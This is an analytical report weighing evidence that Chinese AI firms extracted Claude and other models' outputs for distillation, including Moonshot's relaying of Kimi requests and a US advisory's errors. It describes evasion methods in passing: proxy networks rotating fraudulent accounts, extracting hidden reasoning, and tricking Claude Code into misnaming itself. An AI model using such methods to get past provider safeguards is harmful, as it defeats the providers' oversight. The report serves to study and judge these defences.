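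To test the route more directly, someone could send Kimi a harmless question containing a long random string, and Anthropic could search its logs for it. If the string turned up, the request must have travelled from Kimi to Claude, whoever owned the account. Anthropic's report doesn't mention such a test. Even a positive result wouldn't show what Moonshot did with the reply.

### What a student gains from real demand

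When an operator relays customers' requests instead of writing the prompts, q reflects what customers actually ask rather than the operator's guess about what the student model will need.

Suppose 70% of customers' requests are vague or incomplete and 30% are clear. The student's average penalty is 2.0 on the vague ones and 0.4 on the clear ones. The operator's written batch, meanwhile, is 95% clear:

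Written batch: L = 0.05 × 2.0 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.48

Real requests: L = 0.70 × 2.0 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 1.52

The student performs much better on the written batch than it would for customers. The written batch also provides little training signal for fixing the problem, because halving the penalty on vague requests would lower L by only 0.05 on that batch, compared with 0.70 on the real requests. An operator could deliberately write vague prompts, but would have to guess which details people leave out.

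Customers also react to the answers, and the collector can use these reactions as rough grades from the person who knows what the task required. If a customer writes "it still crashes", the last reply failed, while a customer who moves on to the next job was probably satisfied.

Anthropic says that Xiaomi, another Chinese company in its report, took customers' sessions with its own MiMo models and replayed them to Claude. This may also have let Xiaomi train MiMo to recover from its own mistakes, such as editing the wrong file, because Claude could continue from the point where MiMo went wrong. A trajectory that Claude produced from the start would contain only Claude's mistakes. Moonshot could have obtained similar examples by switching customers to Claude partway through a session, though Anthropic doesn't say that it did.

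### What the collector gives up

A collector who relies on customers' requests can't control how hard the questions are. The s1 team selected hard questions, but customers often ask for routine emails and simple formulas.

Choosing which customers' requests to relay restores some control. Anthropic says DeepSeek checked incoming requests for signs of coding harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenCode, then relayed requests from selected users of those tools to Opus. That would shift q towards agentic coding without anyone at DeepSeek writing a prompt.

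Checking the answers is also harder. A competition problem has a known solution, and the tasks in SWE-smith came with tests, but a request for a marketing plan has neither. Even when a customer wants working code, the rest of the project is usually on the customer's computer, so the collector can read the session but can't easily rerun the task. This makes the task poorly suited to reinforcement learning.

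Xiaomi apparently tried to solve this problem. According to Anthropic, it had Claude reconstruct developers' environments from the transcripts, turn long conversations into cleaner exchanges, and judge the quality of answers. A reconstructed environment could let a student model attempt the task repeatedly. But this takes more queries, and thousands of requests to rebuild environments or clean transcripts look much more like a written batch than the customers' own messages do.

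Real conversations also contain names, passwords and company secrets. A model can memorise rare strings from its training data and repeat them to other users, so a careful collector would have to remove these details.

### Serving customers or collecting data

Moonshot could have relayed requests simply to give customers better answers, or because it was short of computing power. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions on 19 July, when demand for K3 neared the limit of its computing capacity. Huang Zhenxin, its head of enterprise business, said the company would rather give up new income than let service for paying customers get worse. Sending some requests elsewhere would fit that priority.

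Anthropic doesn't give the dates of the ten days, so it isn't clear whether they overlapped with the shortage. The relay also seems too small to have helped much. 李 reports that Moonshot's annualised revenue had passed $300 million by mid-June and cites an estimate by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, of $0.94 for a typical K3 task. At that price, the revenue would pay for about 870,000 tasks a day, compared with 30,000 relayed requests. The comparison is rough because K3 wasn't out in June and many customers pay by subscription.

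Cost is another clue. The same estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is $1.80 per task, so a company that charged K3's price and paid Anthropic's would lose $0.86 on each one. It might accept that loss if it also wanted the data. But Anthropic says the proxy services behind such campaigns often use stolen payment cards and API keys, so Moonshot may have paid much less than full price.

Anthropic's accounts of other companies show how resale and data collection can be combined or separated.

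| Company | Who received Claude's replies | Link to training, according to Anthropic | Exchanges attributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi customers | Saved some exchanges and extracted reasoning | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Selected users of coding harnesses | Collected exchanges and extracted reasoning | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Xiaomi | No sign that customers did | Replayed saved sessions to make training data | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
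| SenseTime | Users of outside intermediaries | Bought the intermediaries' logs | No figure given |
| MiniMax | Customers of a reseller run through a shell company | Inferred from how the service was set up | No figure given |

Xiaomi's case is the clearest because it involved queries whose answers no customer received, so serving customers can't explain them. MiniMax's case is much weaker. Anthropic points out that the reseller hid its connection to MiniMax and offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models, but a business that sells access to blocked American models has little reason to stock Chinese models that its customers can easily get elsewhere. In SenseTime's case, one company collected the exchanges and another trained on them, so an intermediary's main business can be resale even when its logs end up as training data.

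The fact that Moonshot saved exchanges proves little by itself, because any chat service has to store conversations if customers want to reopen them, and it may need them to investigate complaints. The attempts to recover hidden reasoning are better evidence of data collection, since a customer who already has an answer gains nothing when the company requests the reasoning in a separate session. OpenAI attributed part of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot, which also suggests data collection.

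Moonshot's records could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty about why it relayed requests. If it relayed requests that Kimi handled badly, or relayed them only when its own computers were full, that would suggest it was trying to maintain its service. If it favoured the kinds of task its training team needed, kept relaying when it had spare capacity, and copied the replies into training files, that would suggest it was collecting training data. It could have been doing both, in which case customers' payments would have helped pay for the data.

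Later reporting, based on anonymous sources, supports the view that Moonshot wanted training data. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Moonshot had started distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Reuters' sources, people familiar with the matter, said it was getting harder to get training data from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI、Anthropic反蒸餾奏效 中國Kimi遭爆轉向Google、Meta模型* (2026). These reports don't show how much of the data came from relayed requests.

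### Moonshot's denial

Moonshot declined to comment on the relaying allegation, NDTV Profit reports. Its main denial came seven weeks earlier, on 21 July, when Huang said Kimi K3 was not a distilled copy of existing models and that the model's improvement came from original work on its underlying architecture.

He cited three techniques. One is a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, which he said achieves the same result with half the usual data. The others are a method for handling very long inputs and a way of passing information between the model's layers. All three concern how efficiently a model learns or runs, not where Moonshot got the examples for later stages of training, so Huang could be right about the architecture even if Moonshot also trained on Claude's outputs.

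White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had made a more specific accusation, that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to develop K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers responded that nobody had produced evidence for this. Dir.bg's *Разследване* quotes Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, who said Fable had been public only since 1 July. He thought two weeks was too short to generate the data, train a model and release it.

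Anthropic's September report doesn't support the claim about Fable either. According to the report, the campaigns targeted Opus-class models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, another Chinese company. Hancock's objection doesn't rule out that older Claude models contributed, which Moonshot had allegedly been querying since before February.

K3 also sometimes called itself Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a screenshot of this and an analysis by Greenblatt, who found that it happened in a significant share of replies. Many people took it as a sign of distillation, but relaying could also explain it. If Moonshot was forwarding some requests to Claude at the time, some of those replies may have come from Claude.

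林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, notes that testers need to know which model did a task before they credit Kimi with it. Moonshot promised to publish K3's weights by 27 July. A copy running on someone else's computer, with no connection to Moonshot's service, can't forward anything to Claude. If that copy also calls itself Claude, the name must come from its training, though it could have learned the name from Claude conversations that other people had posted online.

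## The United States advisory of September 2026 and the quality of the evidence

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published joint advisory AA26-251A. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

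The agencies list the models each company queried and the abilities it wanted, and the table gives a selection. The details for Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, come from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

| Company | Period | Some of the models listed | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 | Legal tasks, writing, agentic work |
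| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Software engineering, maths |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude Opus, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer-service dialogue |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Opus, Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Coding, agentic work |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning |

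### How resellers hide the real user

The agencies say the companies reached these models through the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms, aggregators (services that offer many developers' models in one place) and a grey market of resellers called transfer stations. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that transfer stations sell access at a fraction of the official price.

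Resellers can sell model access for less than the API price, for example by sharing flat-rate subscriptions. If a plan costs $200 a month and allows use that would cost $1,000 through the API, a reseller can charge half the API price and still make $300.

The customer pays the reseller and sends it a prompt. The reseller's software removes identifying details, picks an account with spare capacity and forwards the prompt from its own server. The provider sees only the name, payment card and internet address linked to that account, all of which may be false or belong to the reseller. If the provider blocks the account, the software switches to another.

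In February, Anthropic described one proxy network that ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Suppose a network of that size carries a million requests, an average of 50 per account, and 10,000 of them come from a company building a training set. If the network assigns requests to accounts at random, only about one account in eleven carries two or more of the company's requests.

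The number of accounts is therefore a poor guide to the number of extractors. Just Security reports more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total for the three companies that Anthropic accused in February. If that total includes the large network, most of the accounts belonged to one intermediary.

Resellers also make it harder to tell who is behind the requests. A provider that traces requests to a transfer station has identified the reseller but not its customers, and a student in Shanghai who wants cheap help with homework may be using the same accounts as an AI company. The company that trains on the replies may not have sent any of the prompts, as in SenseTime's case.

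### The indicators and the recommended responses

Help Net Security lists the advisory's main indicators. The last column of the table adds an innocent explanation for each.

| Indicator | How extraction could cause it | Who else might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant use, day and night | A program sends prompts without a break | A business processing documents overnight |
| A new subscription that quickly reaches its limit | An operator adds it to a busy pool | A programmer switching from another provider |
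| Enterprise-scale traffic on an individual plan | Many users or programs share the account | A small firm that hasn't upgraded |
| Coordinated behaviour across accounts | One program controls them all | Students doing the same class exercise |
| Sudden changes in identifying metadata | The operator changes route | A traveller or someone using a VPN |

These indicators mostly detect automation and account sharing. A transfer station that served only students and programmers could show all of them even if nobody trained a model on the replies. SecureWorld mentions thousands to millions of queries on a single topic as another indicator, and this one is more closely related to training. The agencies say that volume far exceeds legitimate use, but a large bank's chatbot could also produce it.

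The agencies recommend that providers improve their detection, alter replies to suspected extractors, and share information with other model companies, cloud platforms and aggregators. Altering replies is the most contentious of these. A provider might shorten the model's reasoning, have the model reach the correct answer by different routes, vary the style, or switch the customer to a weaker model. It could also add controlled noise to the outputs (differential privacy), though this can make them less accurate.

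The provider wouldn't tell the suspected extractor about these countermeasures, because the extractor could then try another route. But the agencies say some operators already check replies for signs of them.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that ordinary customers mistaken for extractors would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's responses. But a provider that has mistaken an evaluator for an extractor won't know to tell them, and the evaluator may then publish a score that is too low.

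Sharing information would help when an operator splits a batch between services, because each provider sees only part of it. SecureWorld points out that competing AI companies have no established way to share such information, and that the agencies don't specify who would organise the sharing. Sharing would, however, make the companies' accusations less independent of one another.

### Models released after the students they supposedly trained

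The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the release dates show that this can't be entirely right.

| Model on the agencies' list | Public release | Next release in DeepSeek's V3 or R1 series |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Updated V3, March 2025 |
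| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | Updated R1, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Updated R1, six days later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" because OpenAI released no models with exactly those names. The agencies may mean GPT-4.1 mini and nano, which came out in April 2025.

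DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, so most of the listed models came too late to help train it, but they could have helped train later versions. For example, DeepSeek could have used Claude 3.7 for the May update to R1 and GPT-5 for V3.2.

The later versions don't solve the problem with the agencies' dates, because GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 weren't publicly available in mid-2025. The simplest explanation is that the agencies gave the wrong end date. If they meant late 2025 and counted V3.2 as a version of V3, every model in the table would fit.

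That would still leave little support for the claim about the original R1. Of the listed models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were clearly available in time, and neither was built to write long reasoning traces. OpenAI's o1 was built to do so and had been available in preview since September 2024, but the agencies don't list it. GPT-4o could have written ordinary answers or graded R1's attempts, but it would have been a poor source of the long reasoning R1 became known for.

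The entries for other companies have similar problems. The agencies say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, a month before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. A December update to M2 could explain this. The list for Moonshot counts one model twice, since "Nano Banana" is a nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights under a licence that allows distillation.

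These errors suggest that the agencies merged lists from several sources without checking them carefully. They don't show that the accusations are false, but they make it harder to trust the agencies when they link a particular teacher model to a particular student model.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek calculated that figure in its technical report on V3 by pricing 2.788 million hours of processor time at $2 an hour, and wrote there that it left out earlier research and experiments. The agencies are right that V3 cost more than $5.6 million in total, but DeepSeek hadn't claimed that the figure was the total cost.

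The distilled data may not have cost much. Epoch AI put R1's supervised fine-tuning set at 6.4 billion tokens. At GPT-4o's late-2024 price of $10 per million output tokens, that much text would have cost $64,000, or about 1% of DeepSeek's figure. If DeepSeek had thrown away nine out of ten replies, the cost would have been $640,000. DeepSeek would have saved more by not having to do the research that went into the teacher model.

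### Four claims that need different evidence

The accusation combines four claims, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the others.

| Claim | Evidence that could settle it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sent the requests | Provider logs that an outsider has checked | Providers' totals and descriptions |
| A named company was responsible | Payment, network or reseller records | Descriptions of such records |
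| The company trained on the replies | Training files or testimony from staff | Documents about other Chinese developers, and similarities in some outputs |
| The training improved the model | The same model trained with and without the replies | Experiments on other models |

The claim about requests has the strongest support in the public record. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which compete with one another, all describe attempts to extract their models' abilities. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. These describe researchers using American models to answer questions, write code and solve difficult problems, and companies developing software to automate the process. The people who wrote the documents had no obvious reason to support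 the American companies' claims. But the review doesn't confirm the totals that providers give for particular campaigns.

Outsiders will find it harder to check who was responsible. In the advisory's attribution section, the agencies list companies, models and abilities but don't explain how they learned of them. They may have intelligence they can't publish. However, some of their examples closely match what Anthropic published seven months earlier, including DeepSeek's requests for step-by-step reasoning and MiniMax's move to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Readers can't tell whether the agencies confirmed Anthropic's account on those points or repeated it.

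The agencies say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's September report doesn't support this claim. The agencies may know something that Anthropic chose not to publish. Still, it is odd that Anthropic, which has the logs, didn't make the more serious accusation itself.

The evidence for the claim about the Chinese government is weaker still. The Next Web notes that the agencies allege the government knew about the campaigns, not that it directed them, and SecureWorld says they give no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated them. Reuters found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but that doesn't show it knew about fraudulent accounts. US officials raised their concerns with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026, so Beijing has known of the accusation since at least then.

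The Reuters documents show that Chinese firms and universities used American models to make training data for Qwen and other systems. That isn't necessarily evidence against Alibaba, which makes Qwen, because anyone can download a Qwen model and train it, as the s1 team did in the United States. For the models named in the advisory, the best public evidence of training on the replies is probably the similarity between Kimi K3's outputs and other models' hidden traces, which is inconclusive.

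The advisory also supports the possibility that some of MiniMax's traffic was ordinary software work. The agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code to write, analyse and refine its own code, but they don't estimate how many requests were for this work.

They add that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into identifying itself as a MiniMax product. A company might do that to keep a model trained on its outputs from calling itself Claude, or to put the company's own name on an internal tool.

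The claim that the replies improved these companies' models has the least support in the public record. Academic experiments show that distillation can greatly improve a student model, but nobody has published a comparison of one of the accused companies' models with and without the disputed data. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central to the companies' work, but scale alone can't show this. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens before fine-tuning, so ten billion tokens of Claude's replies would equal less than 0.1% of that. Such a small share could still matter a great deal in the later stages of training, but the agencies would need to show that it did.

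Later events provide some indirect evidence. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say that safeguards against distillation slowed Z.AI and Moonshot. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says that the safeguards affect post-training for intermediate releases, while limits on computing power affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. His distinction suggests that distillation matters to these companies but doesn't replace the rest of their work.

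But slower progress could have other causes. The United States was also restricting the companies' access to overseas data centres, and engineers who lost Claude as a coding assistant would work more slowly even if they had never trained a model on its replies.

### The White House memo and China's reply

The White House had taken up the issue in April. According to Fudan University's summary, Michael Kratsios issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on the 23rd under the title *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*. He alleged that entities mainly in China were extracting American models' capabilities through proxy accounts. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports that he promised to warn companies, help them coordinate their defences, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

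The Chinese embassy called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. China's Commerce Ministry replied more fully on 9 September, the day after the advisory came out. According to the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use. It accused the United States of using its security agencies to protect private companies and threatened countermeasures if the US government uses distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies.

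The ministry also alleges a double standard, saying that American companies distil Chinese models too. Americans do distil Chinese models. Researchers on the OpenThoughts projects, for example, used them as their default teachers. But Chinese developers had published those models' weights for others to use, whereas the advisory concerns closed models and customers who allegedly hid their identities. The ministry calls the American companies' geographic restrictions unfair but doesn't address the fraudulent accounts.

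Chinese officials seem to have been more flexible in private. At the Chengdu meetings in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to Reuters' sources. They made no concrete commitments.

The Next Web reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Their silence is not evidence either way, since a company facing possible sanctions may have legal reasons not to answer. Moonshot had already denied in July that K3's gains came from distillation.

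### What the accusers stand to gain

American AI companies would benefit if the government restricted their Chinese competitors. The Associated Press reports in *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) that Kimi K3 and other Chinese models are gaining ground in the United States, where some people see them as cheaper alternatives.

The government has its own interests. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) points out that the April memo came out shortly before President Trump travelled to Beijing to seek economic concessions. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, would be "on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft. The advisory followed in September, a few weeks before planned talks between Trump and Xi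 Jinping. This timing gave officials a reason to publish before they had resolved every doubt, though it doesn't make the evidence false.

American companies don't all want the same response. An automatically generated summary from Caixin Global (2026) describes a letter of 24 July from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. The signatories urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate model development with unauthorised data collection. These companies have commercial interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to model developers and Meta publishes open models. The White House says it accepts the distinction, and in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios defends legitimate distillation and objects to "large-scale, covert" campaigns.

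The companies complaining of extraction also face accusations about their own training data. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing American AI companies for allegedly training on their work without permission. These accusations weaken the moral case against DeepSeek and Moonshot, but have no bearing on whether they sent the requests. An author whose books a company used without consent may see little difference between that and a rival training on the company's outputs. One difference is that the Chinese companies allegedly used false accounts and broke terms of service.

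The accusers could test their claims in court, where each side can demand documents and question witnesses. Caixin Global's summary cites a Chinese intellectual property specialist who says that American companies prefer lobbying because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI said that Elon Musk had admitted under cross-examination in a court case to using its models' output to train models at xAI, the American company that makes Grok. The advisory lists Grok among the models that Chinese companies extracted.

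## Why one prompt looks ordinary and a batch may not

In its February post, Anthropic published a two-sentence data-analysis prompt that approximates ones it had seen used repeatedly and at scale. The table breaks it down phrase by phrase.

| Phrase | Why a business might write it | Why someone building a training set might write it |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an expert data analyst" | A role helps set the level and tone of the answer | Every example shows the same skill in the same voice |
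| "combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" | The reader wants sound statistics from someone who understands the trade | Each reply shows the student both method and subject knowledge |
| "deliver data-driven insights" | A manager wants to know what the figures mean | Drawing a conclusion is harder than describing a table, so the student has more to learn |
| "not summaries or visualizations" | The company's software already makes charts | A weaker model can already write summaries |
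| "grounded in real data" | Invented figures could lead to a bad decision | The student would learn to invent figures too |
| "complete and transparent reasoning" | A colleague or auditor has to check the work | The student can imitate the steps as well as the answer |

The request for complete reasoning is the most suspicious part of the prompt because reasoning is valuable training material. But a bank that has to justify its lending decisions to a regulator would ask for the same thing. Anthropic accepts that the prompt may seem harmless by itself.

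The two columns match because both customers want good answers. The student model imitates whatever the teacher model writes, so an operator wants replies that are correct, specific and well explained. An instruction that makes Claude less useful to a business usually makes its replies worse for training too. So a useful training prompt is mostly a good prompt, and its text doesn't show what the customer will do with the reply.

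A chain of 200 garden centres that puts these two sentences in front of each branch's weekly sales figures would send 10,400 requests a year. An operator could put the same sentences in front of 10,400 tables of hospital waiting times, football results and soil samples. Any one of those requests could come from a normal customer. Only the whole set shows that one sender keeps asking about the same shops while the other seems to want practice with every kind of table. Even then, the second sender might be a consultancy with a lot of clients.

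Anthropic faced the same problem in a fraud case. In April 2026 it found that a Chinese studio was using Claude to play more than 4,700 characters on dating apps, which the studio advertised as fully human. According to Anthropic, the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play product, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

Some extraction prompts are easier to recognise because they ask for something the provider doesn't sell. One company that Anthropic doesn't name sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to try to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. A search for repeated wording might have missed these requests, but a person reading a few of them could well have guessed their purpose.

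Screening prompts for dangerous subjects wouldn't be enough to catch extraction. Anthropic says it found in its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject. Anthropic gives no figures, but the finding is consistent with OpenAI's example of a student model that picks up attack skills from harmless coding and defensive work.

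### How little each account may send

Anthropic says hundreds of accounts sent variations of the data-analyst prompt tens of thousands of times. If that meant 30,000 requests from 300 accounts, each account would have sent 100 on average, which a busy analyst could easily do in two weeks.

The published totals allow similar averages for several campaigns. They are approximate, because the companies mostly give rounded figures or minimums.

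| Traffic | Exchanges ÷ accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude campaigns disclosed in February | 16 million ÷ 24,000 | 667, over an unknown period |
| Moonshot's relayed requests | 300,000 ÷ 5,380 | 56 in ten days |
| OpenAI's July peak | 16,000 ÷ more than 4,000 | At most 4 in two days |
| Xiaomi's replayed sessions | 400,000 ÷ 1,500 | 267 in 20 days |
| Zhipu's processing of Claude's reasoning | 770,609 ÷ 273 | 2,823 in ten days |
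| Alibaba's busiest day | 3 million ÷ 3,500 | 857 in one day |

If a coding task takes 40 calls, as in the earlier illustration, 667 exchanges are about 17 tasks. A programmer could finish those in a few days.

Alibaba's accounts were much busier, but 857 exchanges a day is still only about 21 coding tasks. A programmer running several agents at once could manage that, though 3,500 accounts averaging that much would be remarkable. Zhipu's average is 282 exchanges a day per account if all the exchanges went through the 273 accounts, which Anthropic implies but doesn't quite state.

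Averages can also hide heavy users. According to the February disclosure, Moonshot sent over 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, which is at least about 3,400 per account if "hundreds" means no more than 999. If the three companies used separate accounts, DeepSeek's and MiniMax's would have averaged fewer than 600.

The same could be true within a single campaign. If 5,000 of the 5,380 accounts in Moonshot's relay had sent ten requests each and the other 380 had sent about 658 each, the average would still be 56. Anthropic hasn't published the distribution, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the typical account was nearly idle.

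Quick bans may also lower the averages, because an account that is banned early can't send much. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, often within two hours of a campaign starting.

The averages probably also understate the accounts' total activity, because OpenAI counted only requests that fitted an extraction pattern. Its 4,000 users may have sent many others.

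### Ordinary work that produces similar batches

A provider can learn more by adding up requests across accounts, but a lot of legitimate work also produces large, repetitive batches.

A company that tests a model on a benchmark sends hard questions with definite answers, often several times each. Three runs through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, at 40 calls per task, would produce 60,000 exchanges. The provider can recognise the questions only if the benchmark is public. A match is mild evidence of testing, because developers usually try to keep test questions out of training data. Training a model on them would make its scores on that benchmark meaningless.

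A company that uses Claude to grade its own product produces the same pattern of prompts as a developer that uses a teacher model to score a student model's answers. If the company grades 2,000 customer-service conversations a day, it would reach DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in 75 days.

OpenAI's revised rules distinguish these uses by what the customer does with the grades, which OpenAI's logs would not show. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) reports that, from 20 November 2026, customers may not use OpenAI's models to supply scores, rankings or corrections for training a competing model, or to select and filter data for that purpose.

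Bulk document processing uses a fixed template and produces constant traffic. An insurer might have a model work through the night to pull the date, cause and amount from 300,000 claim letters. The model's replies would be short and routine, while someone collecting reasoning wants long answers to difficult questions. But a law firm that has a model look for risks in thousands of contracts would also get long answers.

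Coding products send requests that open with identical instructions, as agent batches do, and like resellers they pass on requests from many people. According to Infobae, OpenAI now requires services to get permission before giving other people direct access to its models. This doesn't cover apps that only use a model to provide a feature of their own. The requirement should help OpenAI recognise honest intermediaries, but a reseller that hides its business is unlikely to apply.

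Academic data collection can resemble extraction even more closely. Yang and colleagues made 17,906 attempts for SWE-smith, each with up to 75 steps, which may have taken as many as 1.3 million calls to Claude. Other academic projects don't train a model. A researcher studying bias, for example, might send one job application thousands of times and change only the applicant's name, so the provider would see repetitive prompts on a narrow subject.

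Some academic work is extraction on a smaller scale. Alpaca's developers knew about OpenAI's ban on competing models but published what they had done. Their openness distinguishes them from a company using false accounts, but a provider watching their traffic arrive might not have known about it.

With authorised distillation, even the training can be identical. Only the provider's permission differs, and the provider can check that in its own records.

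### What the campaigns left behind

The table compares the campaigns Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have described. The last column lists signs the companies published, which aren't always the ones that first alerted them. Anthropic's September report rarely explains how an investigation began.

| Campaign | Ability sought | Material collected or sought | Volume | Accounts | Published signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
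| DeepSeek, disclosed February | Reasoning, grading, avoiding censored topics | Explanations, grades, rewrites | Over 150,000 | No separate figure | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods |
| Moonshot, disclosed February | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Replies to such tasks; later, reasoning traces | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Metadata matching staff profiles |
| MiniMax, disclosed February | Agentic coding, tool use | Replies to such tasks | Over 13 million | No separate figure | Metadata, infrastructure, match with product plans |
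| Unnamed operators using Gemini | Reasoning in many languages | Reasoning traces | Over 100,000 | No figure | An instruction about language, with very varied questions |
| OpenAI, July peak | Reasoning | Protected reasoning | 16,000 in two days | Over 4,000 | An extraction pattern in the prompts |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Coding and agent work | Claude's versions of saved sessions, grades | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Traffic that rose as a free trial ended |
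| Alibaba, May to July | Software engineering, long agent tasks | Reasoning and answers | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | The same added instruction in each request |
| Zhipu, 17 days in June and July | Reasoning, cyber skills | Reasoning traces, grades, training tasks | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day run | Requests to clean up collected reasoning |
| Moonshot's relay, ten days | Whatever customers asked for | Customers' exchanges, reasoning traces | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Attempts to recover reasoning in new sessions |
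| DeepSeek's relay, 14 days in July | Mainly coding | Customers' exchanges, reasoning traces | Over 12.1 million | No figure | Attempts to recover reasoning in new sessions |

Prompts written as a batch tend to repeat the same wording, because the operator wants the same kind of reply many times. Alibaba's batch is the clearest example, since its software added a fixed instruction to every request.

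Prompt wording can connect accounts that individually do very little. In the July campaign to copy OpenAI's models, users in the larger cluster that OpenAI found had related patterns in their prompts, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. A limit on messages per user would hardly have helped.

Written batches often have a narrow focus as well, as MiniMax's did, but the Gemini campaign stood out partly for the breadth of its questions.

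Relayed requests may show neither sign, because customers choose the subjects and the wording. The sessions that Xiaomi replayed to Claude came from hundreds of people and included at least a dozen languages.

In such cases, a provider has to look for other clues, like timing. Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model and then extended it, and most of the traffic to Claude began just as the trial was ending. Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi may have planned the trial to gather developers' sessions. That is possible, but free trials are a common way to launch a product, and Xiaomi would have had the most sessions to replay at the end of the trial even if it had thought of the idea halfway through.

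Several customers can share one account. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider that treated each account as one customer would see the three companies' requests as a single, more varied stream.

Collectors may still produce a repetitive batch when they process what they have gathered. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu and said most of them were for cleaning material Zhipu had already extracted. A relay operator could avoid this by cleaning its transcripts with its own model.

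### Why trade-secret law fits poorly

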